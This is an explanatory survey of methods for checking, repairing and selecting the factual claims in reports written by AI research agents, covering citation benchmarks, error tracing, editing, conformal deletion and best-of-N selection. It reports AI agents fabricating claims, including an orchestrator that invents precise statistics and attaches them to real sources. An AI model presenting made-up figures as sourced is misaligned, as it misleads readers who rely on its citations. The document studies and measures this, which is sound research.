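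For *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial agents write investment reports on large US companies. One report gave February 2024 as the date when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed an investigation into Amazon, and cited the regulator's page on the case. The timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

Another report said that Synopsys bought the software company Ansys for about $35 billion. Other sources confirm the figure, but the link the report cited led to an error page. The researchers found no copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and concluded that it had never existed. They are probably right, although the archive doesn't hold every page. A third report correctly said that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares, but the article it cited doesn't give the number of shares.

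The table adds the earlier example of a press release that gives the wrong traffic figure for Eastmere.

| Cited sentence | Link works? | Page relevant? | Page supports it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator closed the case in February 2024 | Yes | Yes | No, it gives another date | No, if the regulator's page is right |
| The acquisition is worth about $35 billion | No | No page to check | No page to check | Yes |
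| Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares | Yes | Yes | No, it doesn't mention them | Yes |
| Traffic in Eastmere fell by 14% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Checking the cited page or the open web

To check a report's citations, a checker opens the page cited for each claim and looks for support there. Haque and colleagues did this for all four agents, which ran on models from 2025. These are the results for reports that followed the format of one investment research firm:

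| Agent | Cited source supports the claim | Claim not found in cited source | Link inaccessible, too general or changeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

The paper calls the middle category the "hallucination rate", but it can include true claims, such as one about the number of Amazon shares. When the agents followed a second firm's format, the share of Gemini's claims missing from the cited source fell to 11.7%, but the share with unusable links rose to 43.3%, so its support rate fell to 45.0%.

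Checking against the open web tests whether any good evidence supports a claim, whether or not the report cites it. This can confirm the Amazon figure and might expose the error in the Eastmere press release. It also works on text without citations, and Haque and colleagues used it this way to check reports by professional analysts. For one firm, the web supported 75.9% of the claims, 19.4% could not be verified and 4.7% appeared to be wrong. OpenAI's agent scored 86.0%, but its claims only had to match their cited pages, so these figures don't show that it was more accurate than the analysts.

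*ReportBench* (2025) compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones against the web, leaving out opinions, vague statements and common knowledge.

Neither method establishes that a source is reliable. Haque and colleagues measured this separately by sorting websites into high-trust ones, such as the US financial regulator's, and low-trust ones, such as the social network X. In the first firm's format, 88% of citations from OpenAI's agent were to high-trust sites, compared with 55% for Grok's. But a website's name is only a rough guide to whether a particular page is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that no current benchmark checks every step from the claim, through the citation and source passage, to the source's reliability.

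### Picking the statements to check

In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) check reports against the open web regardless of their citations. Their system first divides a report into parts. An agent, instructed not to check every sentence, then picks out the key statements in each part, favouring numbers, dates, events, places and people that outside sources can confirm. The agent searches for evidence, using the surrounding text and the original task as context, and labels each statement "right", "wrong" or "unknown".

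A statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content counts as wrong. If part of it is correct and the rest can't be verified, it counts as unknown. Suppose a report says that Eastmere's charge began in March 2019 and cut traffic by 14%. If the date is right, the statement counts as wrong if traffic actually fell by 6%, and as unknown if the search finds no traffic count.

The researchers collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems in 2025. The table gives the averages per report for four of the systems.

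| System | Statements checked | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% |
| Gemini | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |

DeepSeek's reports contained few wrong statements, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it avoids false claims. But the reports also had far fewer statements to check, and about 7% of those were wrong, compared with about 5% of Gemini's.

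All nine systems had more unknown statements than wrong ones. The choice of statements affects the share that are right, because an agent that picks easily checked facts will find evidence for more of them.

Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the automatic verdicts matched theirs 73% of the time when "wrong" and "unknown" counted as one category. Another review covered only disagreements, as the SAFE study did, and its reviewer sided with the automatic checker in 70% of the 20 cases. However, the reviewer had help from GPT-5.2, a model from the same family as the checker.

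### Working links and unsupported sentences

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured three of the four properties separately. They had 14 models write cited reports on research questions from a pool of 130. A program extracted the sentences and links without using a language model. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage.

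The first test was whether the link opened. In the second, a judge decided whether the page covered the same topic as the sentence. In the third, called Fact Check, a judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. A sentence failed this test if the page contradicted it, didn't mention its facts or left the matter uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate Fact Check.

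| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a working page on the right subject, but fewer than half of its citations passed the third test. The sentences that failed were not necessarily false. In the test by Wang and colleagues, no system had more than about 15% of its statements marked wrong. The two studies used different models and questions, but the gap between their results would make sense if many unsupported sentences were true or uncheckable.

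The way the program assigns citations may also lower the scores. If a writer meant a link to cover only the last sentence of a passage, the earlier sentences can fail because the program matches them to a page the writer didn't cite for them.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching an agent could do, from 2 tool calls to 150. The share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which the models find relevant pages but lose track of which page each fact came from. The results fit that explanation, but longer searches may also produce more sentences that combine several pages, which are less likely to pass when the judge compares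 a sentence with one page at a time.

### Where the errors enter

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, the agent may have invented the claim, or found it on one page and cited another. The finished report doesn't show which happened. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with two checks. The first compares the claim with its cited documents. If they don't support it, the second looks through everything the agent retrieved. If another retrieved document supports the claim, the agent cited the wrong source. Otherwise, the claim counts as a fabrication.

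The researchers checked claims made during the research process as well as those in the final report. Of the claims made by OpenAI's agent, 14.6% were fabricated and 7.5% cited the wrong source. For Salesforce's open-source agent, 10.6% were fabricated and 21.4% cited the wrong source, so better citations would have fixed about two thirds of its failures. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose 100 tasks that tended to produce errors, including 25 questions with no valid answer.

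Errors can also affect later steps. If an agent wrongly concludes that Eastmere's charge applies only to lorries, it may spend its next searches on lorries. Such steps were rare, making up at most 1.8% of any agent's planned actions. But when Zhan and colleagues linked errors that seemed to depend on each other, more than 57% of the errors that began these chains for the Gemini and OpenAI agents came in the first third of the process. Checking only the final report would be too late to redirect those searches.

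In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied systems that divide the work among several agents. A searcher retrieves and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Nvidia's AI-Q also has a planner that writes an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

Their method judges each agent only against the material it received:

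1. Find the input passages that support the agent's sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. Remove the passages that had no citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the agent left them out.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats. If these don't support it, its citations are incomplete.

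The method traces an error by first testing the agent that wrote the final sentence. If that agent passes, the method tests the agent that supplied the passage, and so on until it finds an error or reaches a source document. The researchers ran it on 20 research tasks.

| System | Sentences needing citations that had supporting ones | Where the errors began |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
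| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% |

The method traced no errors in the final reports to AI-Q's planner. The most common fault differed between systems. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the reporter's internal notes instead of web pages, a fault that a developer could fix without changing the facts. In TrajectoryKit, which used a smaller model throughout, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source.

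The orchestrator's large share of failures in AI-Q is surprising, because the researcher made mistakes much more often. In a sample of sentences from each agent, 70.8% of the researcher's contained a mistake, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's sentences may never have reached the report. But the tracing method also works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then leaves out its citation, the method attributes the failure only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of failures in which the orchestrator made the last error, and the researcher may have contributed to more of them than its 14.8% suggests.

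Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. In the other, they replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages. Each fix raised the share of sentences with supporting citations from 64.5% to about 70%, without significantly changing the quality score. That gain isn't much larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points. The method's labels also matched the final human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

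### Sentences that combine several sources

Suppose a report says, "Eastmere's charge cut traffic by 14%, more than twice the fall in Norwick, where drivers pay less." Norwick is another invented town. One page gives Eastmere's figures and another gives Norwick's, and neither mentions the other town.

If the judge compared the sentence with each page separately, as Onweller and colleagues do, the sentence would fail both times, even if every detail were correct. Accepting it when either page supports one part would be too lenient. The judge has to read the two pages together, as in the method of Hirsch and colleagues, and confirm that the citations cover both parts.

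The judge then has to check the comparison, because the two falls may cover different periods, or one count may include the ring road. The chance of a reading error also grows with the number of pages. If the judge has an independent 90% chance of reading each page correctly, it has an 81% chance of reading both correctly and a 73% chance of reading three correctly.

A sentence such as "every town with a charge saw less traffic" is harder still to check, because a page that the report doesn't cite could refute it, and a checker that opens only the cited pages would miss that page. Zhan and colleagues found that agents tended to overlook such pages. They grouped similar passages in the retrieved documents and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups. The agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, so they were less likely to use a finding that only a few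 passages reported.

Such sentences also seem to contain more errors. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a search at once, and 62.0% of its sentences had mistakes. The systems used different models, which accounts for some of the gap. MS-Agent's orchestrator, which ran on GPT-5 and combined material from the whole report, had a mistake rate of 16.8%.

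### Comparing values and judging interpretations

A checker can treat the exact and interpretive parts of such a sentence differently. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Sauron, that does this when grading the work of AI agents. An investigator model proposes a claim and specifies where the evidence is. A separate verifier retrieves the original text or value from that location.

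The verifier mechanically compares a claim about an exact value, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the cited source. An interpretive claim, such as one about why a household overspent, goes to an isolated judge that is given only the claim and the cited passage. This isolation is meant to keep the investigator's earlier reasoning from influencing the judge. The verifier rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

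The investigator then proposes an overall verdict, which the system accepts only if the verified claims support it. In one example, a saved report gave a household's Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data gave $1,832.48. Sauron verified each figure against its own source before concluding that they didn't match. The same order would work for the sentence about Eastmere and Norwick, with each town's figures checked before the comparison.

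Sanayei and colleagues tested the verifier Sauron on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for the best existing verifier, and cost 23% less. In a separate test with planted faults, it detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions.

None of these tests involved cited web reports, where exact comparison is harder. A savings goal has its own field in a database, but a web page may contain several percentages, and finding "14%" there doesn't show that it refers to traffic in the town centre. Exact comparison also needs a rule for rounding. Haque and colleagues allowed a difference of 1% when they checked the analysts' reports, so the check marked a $6 billion acquisition as an error because a company filing gave $6.5 billion. The $35 billion figure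 for Ansys is correct, but it would fail under Sauron's rule for missing sources because its link is dead.

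## What can be done with a claim that fails the check?

A person or program revising an answer can correct a failed claim, weaken it, delete it, flag it for the reader or search again. Suppose the briefing for Calder Bay includes this passage:

> Eastmere began charging cars to enter its centre in March 2017. Traffic in the centre fell by 14% in the first year. The charge was therefore already in force when the town's ring road opened in 2018.

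The charge actually began in March 2019. The table shows what each option would do to the first sentence.

| Option | First sentence afterwards | What the option needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Eastmere began charging cars to enter its centre in March 2019. | A source that gives the right date |
| Weaken | Eastmere began charging cars to enter its centre in the late 2010s. | Evidence for the rough period |
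| Delete | Eastmere charges cars to enter its centre. | Only the failed check |
| Flag | Eastmere began charging cars to enter its centre in March 2017 (date unconfirmed). | A reader willing to look it up |
| Search again | No change yet | A search that reaches better evidence |

The best option depends on why the claim failed. If the search found a council notice from 2019 that contradicts the claim's date, a program can correct the date. If the search found nothing about the date, the claim may still be true, so flagging it or searching again may be better than deleting it.

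None of the changes in the table repairs the third sentence. Correcting the date makes it false, because the ring road opened before the charge began. Weakening or deleting the date leaves the third sentence unsupported. A proper repair has to cover every statement that relied on the wrong one.

### Editing the text to match the evidence

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) automates the first option. It takes a finished text from any language model and revises it in four steps. PaLM, a Google language model, performs every step except retrieval.

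1. **Questions.** PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system pools the results.
2. **Retrieval.** Google returns five pages for each question. The system cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the passage that best matches the question.
3. **Agreement test.** PaLM writes down the answer that the text implies and the answer that the passage implies, then decides whether they match.
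4. **Edit.** If they don't match, PaLM identifies the wrong words and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. The system discards edits that change more than 50 characters or half the text.

The last two steps repeat for each passage, so each edit starts from the text the previous one produced. In one case, the text said an Indian pay commission submitted its report in 2016. The search found a passage dating the report to 19 November 2015, and the edit changed only the year.

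Searching with questions helps avoid pages that repeat the claim. One text said that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article that made the same claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

The agreement test prevents needless edits. Without it, the system changed a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, replacing ocean currents with ballast water from ships. It did so because the retrieved passage described ballast water as a major route for invasive species, though it didn't mention the starfish.

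Some bad edits got through anyway. The system changed a 1980s television series' network from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, after finding a page that invited people to watch it there. It also corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but, as in the ring road example, left in place the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.

The system also tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, because it edits a claim only when the evidence contradicts it. It can correct a wrong date, but it will usually leave in an invented detail that no web page mentions.

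### Why an editor needs two measures

Gao and colleagues grade a revision on attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of sentences that the retrieved passages fully support, according to human annotators. Preservation is zero if the annotators think the revision changed the original's intent. Otherwise it is

1 − (characters changed / characters in the original),

with a minimum of zero. The Eastmere passage has 200 characters, so changing 2017 to 2019 gives a preservation score of 0.995.

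An editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the whole answer with a copy of any retrieved page, or a perfect preservation score by changing nothing. The researchers therefore combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, as F1@K does with precision and recall.

The next table shows the results for PaLM's answers to factual questions. EFEC is an older editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that can search and revise. LaMDA starts from a lower figure because its own search found different evidence.

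| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% | 24.9% |

EFEC scored highest on attribution partly because it often cut an answer down to one sentence. For example, it reduced the passage about the pay commission to the true statement that the commission was created in 2014, leaving out the chairman and the report.

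Even after RARR's edits, more than half the sentences lacked full support. The researchers were able to fix 30 of the answers by hand, editing until the evidence supported everything while preserving 88% of the original. Much of RARR's shortfall probably came from its search, which worked well for named people and events but poorly for general statements such as "Video games require electricity".

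A much smaller model can do the editing if it has suitable training data. In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 summarise web passages and then insert errors such as wrong dates and swapped names into the summaries. A small T5 model learned to restore the original summaries using the passages. The 6,000 training examples cost about $250.

The small editor raised the attribution of PaLM's answers to factual questions from 44.8% to 59.8%, while RARR raised it to 53.8%. The small editor also preserved slightly more of the text than RARR. These figures come from an automatic measure, so they aren't comparable with the human ratings in the table. Chen and colleagues also found that their editor never reduced the attribution of an answer that was already nearly perfect, while RARR sometimes did.

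### Checking without a search

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to revise an answer without searching for sources. A model writes a draft, plans questions that would test its facts, answers them from memory and then writes a final version.

This can work because a model may answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a long answer. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. On similar list questions, about 17% of the names given by Llama 65B, an early Meta model, were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

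The model has to answer the questions without seeing its draft, because it tends to repeat errors already in the prompt. In the strictest version, each question goes into a separate prompt, and a further prompt compares each answer with the draft. Questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than "Was she born in New York?", because models tended to agree with any answer included in the question.

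The table shows the results for Llama 65B's biographies, scored with FActScore's method.

| Version | Facts supported | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Questions answered separately, then compared with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of what the revision removed. Supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. The results were less favourable for the list questions. On one set, the most precise version reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but it also reduced correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

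The method can't catch an error that the model repeats when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering and other specialised fields, where answers depend on detailed and often updated information. Dhuliawala and colleagues themselves expected adding search to bring further gains.

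The results for RARR and Chain-of-Verification are now mainly of historical interest because they come from 2022 and 2023 models. Current models make different errors and follow editing instructions better. More recently, Zhu and colleagues added a claim-by-claim check to a research agent, which made its reports less likely to adopt a planted false conclusion. But they tracked only one false conclusion per report, so their results don't show how the check affected other claims.

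*Only Say What You Know* reports another recent test, in which GPT-5 revised 1,000 answers using labels from VeriScore that marked which steps of the original reasoning had enough support. It was told to drop or soften anything based on steps without enough support and to add nothing new. The average share of supported claims rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. By GPT-5's own check, 96% of the revised answers contained nothing beyond the original answer and reasoning.

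### Deleting claims to reach a chosen error rate

Deleting a claim is simpler than correcting it, but you have to decide how doubtful a claim must be before you delete it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, give each claim a confidence score and delete those that score below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled examples, aiming for a chosen probability, such as 90%, that every remaining claim in an answer is correct.

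Suppose people have labelled the claims in 99 answers as true or false, and the acceptable error rate is 10%. Each answer's value is the highest score that any of its false claims received. The threshold must be at least that high to remove all of that answer's false claims. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.

Next, sort the 99 values from lowest to highest. With n labelled answers and an error rate of α, the threshold is the value at position

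k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th value. If that value is 0.82 and a new answer has claims scoring 0.95, 0.88, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.60, the method keeps the first three.

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. If the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked together. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the method deletes every false claim. In the other ten, at least one false claim survives.

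A stricter error target needs more labelled answers. With n labelled answers, the smallest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 10% rate requires at least 9 and a 1% rate at least 99.

The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the threshold would then delete far more true claims. The best practical score in the experiments came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many repeated the claim. A checker's confidence after reading retrieved evidence could also serve as the score.

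### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The labelled answers and the new ones must be interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A threshold based on biographies may therefore fail on policy briefings, or after a developer updates the model.

The 90% is also an average. If half the requests concern famous people and half obscure ones, the method could produce fully correct answers for 98% of the first group and 82% of the second. The result also varies with the labelled sample. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

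The guarantee defines "correct" by the labels on the examples, so if an automatic checker assigns those labels and sometimes accepts false claims, the guarantee covers only what that checker would accept. The model that joins the remaining claims into readable text must not add or drop any. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

A guarantee that every claim in an answer is true can be hard to meet, because a single false claim breaks it. If an answer has 20 claims with independent errors, each must be about 99.5% likely to be true for a 90% chance that all 20 are true.

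Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, labelling 50 answers by hand for each of three kinds of task. For biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from about 25% to 80%, but the method deleted about half the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points for general questions, where the method deleted a quarter of the claims, and by about as much for mathematics problems, where it deleted a tenth of the steps. The method would delete fewer claims if the model made fewer errors or the score separated true claims from false ones better.

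Deletion can also change what an answer means. GPT-4's answer to a question about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a request for more information to identify the right one. After deletion, only a short description of the blues musician Sleepy John Estes remained. Each remaining claim was correct, but readers could no longer see that the question might be about someone else.

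### Keeping claims together or making them vaguer

The guarantee holds for any procedure that shortens or weakens an answer step by step, not just for deleting claims one at a time. The last step must leave no claims, and the threshold must come from the same procedure. This flexibility allows two improvements.

The first keeps dependent claims together. Suppose the date in the Eastmere passage scores 0.60, the fall in traffic 0.90 and the claim about the ring road 0.85. A threshold of 0.82 would delete the date but keep the ring road claim that relies on it. A revised procedure could lower each claim's score to match the lowest-scoring claim it depends on, if that score is below its own. The ring road claim would then score 0.60 and be deleted along with the date. The remaining text would make more sense but be shorter.

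The second option is to try making a claim less specific before deleting it. "March 2017" could become "the late 2010s", which is true and still useful to the council. Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate the idea with increasingly general answers to where Abraham Lincoln was born, but in their experiments they only delete claims. Weakening claims would need more labelling, because someone would have to check whether each vaguer version is true.

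How much content to give up depends on what errors cost. *Only Say What You Know* puts this as a simple rule. If including a true claim is worth u and including a false one costs c, a claim is worth keeping when its probability of being true is at least

c / (u + c).

If a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the cutoff is 80%. A council might reasonably require more certainty about the traffic figure than about the month the charge began.

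### Leaving doubtful claims out while writing

*Only Say What You Know* describes calibration-aware generation, which aims to keep unreliable claims out of the answer instead of repairing them afterward. The model reasons about the question as usual but labels each step as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable steps. It learned this from examples in which VeriScore had checked the reasoning steps and GPT-5 had revised the answers based on those checks. The trained model doesn't need to search for sources to label the steps.

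The table shows average results on five sets of prompts. Precision and recall are the two parts of VeriScore's F1@K.

| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

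Training Qwen3-14B to refuse questions it was likely to get wrong reduced its average F1@K from 67.5% to 44.2%, while the new method raised it to 73.1%. When a model refuses a question, it also leaves out the parts of the answer it would have gotten right.

The recall figures may understate what readers lose. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, yet its recall fell by only about one point. Because recall is capped, an answer with twice the target number of supported claims can lose half of them without lowering its recall. Some of the missing text was probably filler, but recall doesn't measure how much.

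Precision also remained low on difficult subjects. For biographies, Qwen3-14B's precision rose from 35.8% to 48.4%, so more than half the claims were still unsupported. These are fairly small models answering from memory, and larger ones with web access would start with higher precision.

### Feedback and another attempt

A checker can also send its findings back to the model and ask for a new answer. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* with DeepVerifier, a system that checks research agents on questions with short answers.

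DeepVerifier first summarises which sources an agent visited and what it found there, because the agent's full record of its work averaged 8.2 million tokens, or word pieces. It compares the summary with a list of 13 common kinds of failure, such as relying on a secondary source. It then writes at most three follow-up questions about the weakest points, and a second agent looks up the answers. A judge then rates the original answer from 1 to 4. If the rating is 1 or 2, the first agent tries again with specific advice.

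With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, rose from about 52% to a peak of 60% after four rounds, and from about 52% to 63.5% on the questions that required web browsing. The paper's abstract gives gains of 8% to 11% for GAIA and a second benchmark, XBench-DeepSearch, but the detailed results for XBench-DeepSearch show a gain of only 6 points at the best round and 3 points after ten rounds. Reporting the best round also favors the method, since a user wouldn't know in advance when to stop.

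More rounds eventually stopped helping because the checker sometimes rejected correct answers. In a test on 90 web questions, its reported error rates imply that it caught 30 of 42 wrong answers and rejected 10 of 48 correct ones. Early rounds fixed many wrong answers. In later rounds, few fixable ones remained, but the agent still replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

These gains don't carry over directly to long prose. Three follow-up questions may be enough to test one short answer, but a research report can contain dozens of separate claims. A loop that stops only when every claim passes might never stop. If a checker has an independent 95% chance of accepting each true claim, a report of 60 true claims would pass only about 5% of the time.

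Retrying a long answer also risks more than retrying a short one. An agent that retries a GAIA question replaces one answer, and the benchmark's answer key shows whether the change helped. An agent that rewrites a briefing to fix one date may also change or drop a traffic figure that had passed the check. The checker would then have to examine the whole briefing again, and there would be no answer key to show whether the new version was better.

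## Can claim scores pick the best of several drafts?

Rewriting an answer to fix one claim can damage others. Best-of-N sampling avoids this by choosing one of N drafts and leaving it as it is. With a claim checker as the selector, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N drafts for the same prompt.
2. Split every draft into claims with the same splitter.
3. Search for evidence on each claim and judge it. If several drafts make the same claim, judge it once and use that verdict for all of them.
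4. Combine each draft's verdicts into a score.
5. Return the draft with the highest score, or none if every score is below a set minimum.

Reusing verdicts in step 3 makes the comparison fairer. Two briefings on Eastmere's road charge might share 15 of their 20 claims, so the choice should depend on the five that differ. If the judge checks the shared claims separately for each draft, chance differences between its verdicts could decide which draft is chosen. Pavlíček and colleagues saw such differences when they repeated the same search.

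### The scoring rule decides the winner

Suppose that three drafts of a briefing get these results, with a target K of 25 supported claims:

| Draft | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.51 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 0.87 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0.75 |

Precision picks A, F1@K picks B, and the number of supported claims picks C.

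The draft with the highest F1@K also depends on K. It is A if K is 10 or less, B if K is between 11 and 49, and C if K is above 50. The median-based K that Song and colleagues use is reasonable for comparing models, but here it would make the choice of briefing for the council depend on how long other models' answers usually are.

A more direct rule is to put a price on errors. If each supported claim is worth one point and each unsupported claim costs c points, a draft's value is

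supported claims − c × unsupported claims.

Draft C scores highest if c, the penalty for each unsupported claim, is below about 0.43. B scores highest if c is between 0.43 and 3, and A if c is above 3. B has 20 more claims than A, 15 of them supported. C has 20 more than B, but only 6 of those are supported, so C is the best choice only when the penalty is small.

If a program deleted the failed claims, C would keep 30 claims and B would keep 24, but more of C's would probably be false. The checker from the earlier example accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so C's score of 60% suggests that only about 20 of its 50 claims are true. About 12 of its 30 remaining claims would then be false, compared with two or three of B's 24.

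### Why the winner's score is too high

A draft can get the highest score because it is the most accurate or because the checker missed more of its mistakes. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the same problem for researchers who test several treatments and report how well the most successful one worked.

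Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and e the standard deviation of the random errors in measuring them. If the true scores and errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, then on average

real lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²),

where the lead is how far the winner is above the average candidate. The measured lead averages about 1.03 × √(s² + e²) with four candidates and 1.77 × √(s² + e²) with 16.

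For example, suppose s is 4 percentage points and e is 8, about the random error the same checker would make on a draft with 20 claims. The top-scoring of four drafts would appear to be 9.2 points above average, but only 1.8 points of that lead would be real. With 16 drafts, the measured lead would grow to 15.8 points and the real one to 3.2. Choosing the top-scoring draft still helps on average, but by much less than its score suggests.

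Hu and Tang tested the effect on systems that improve their own instructions. Qwen models wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of tasks. With 16 tasks, only 1% to 51% of the best version's lead remained on other tasks, depending on the setting. For versions accepted in the first round, the measured gain was on average 9.1 points too high with 16 tasks, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256.

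A draft with 16 claims also gets a score based on only 16 verdicts. This is only a rough comparison with Hu and Tang's scores, because their errors came from the small sample of tasks, while errors in claim scores come from the search and the judge.

Hu and Tang removed the average bias by comparing the starting and current instructions on 64 tasks not used for selection, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A draft has no unused claims left for such a test, because selection already uses all of them. The nearest equivalent is to have a different judge check the winning draft using a new search, since the original judge would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

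### When every draft makes the same mistake

If all eight drafts say that Eastmere's charge began in 2017, the checker can reject that claim every time, but whichever draft it picks will have the wrong date. If each draft independently makes a mistake with probability q, the chance that at least one avoids it is

1 − q^N.

Picking the best of several drafts can correct a wrong date only if at least one draft has the right date. If each draft independently has a 50% chance of getting the date wrong, the chance that at least one of eight drafts has it right is over 99%. If each has a 98% chance of getting it wrong, that chance is only about 15%. The selector also has to prefer the draft with the right date, which may have more errors elsewhere.

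Ahmed and Elafifi compared several Qwen models to find out why small models kept giving nearly the same answer to an open-ended prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model repeated its answers as much as a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 3-billion-parameter version not trained to follow instructions gave varied answers. Instruction training therefore seems to matter more than model size.

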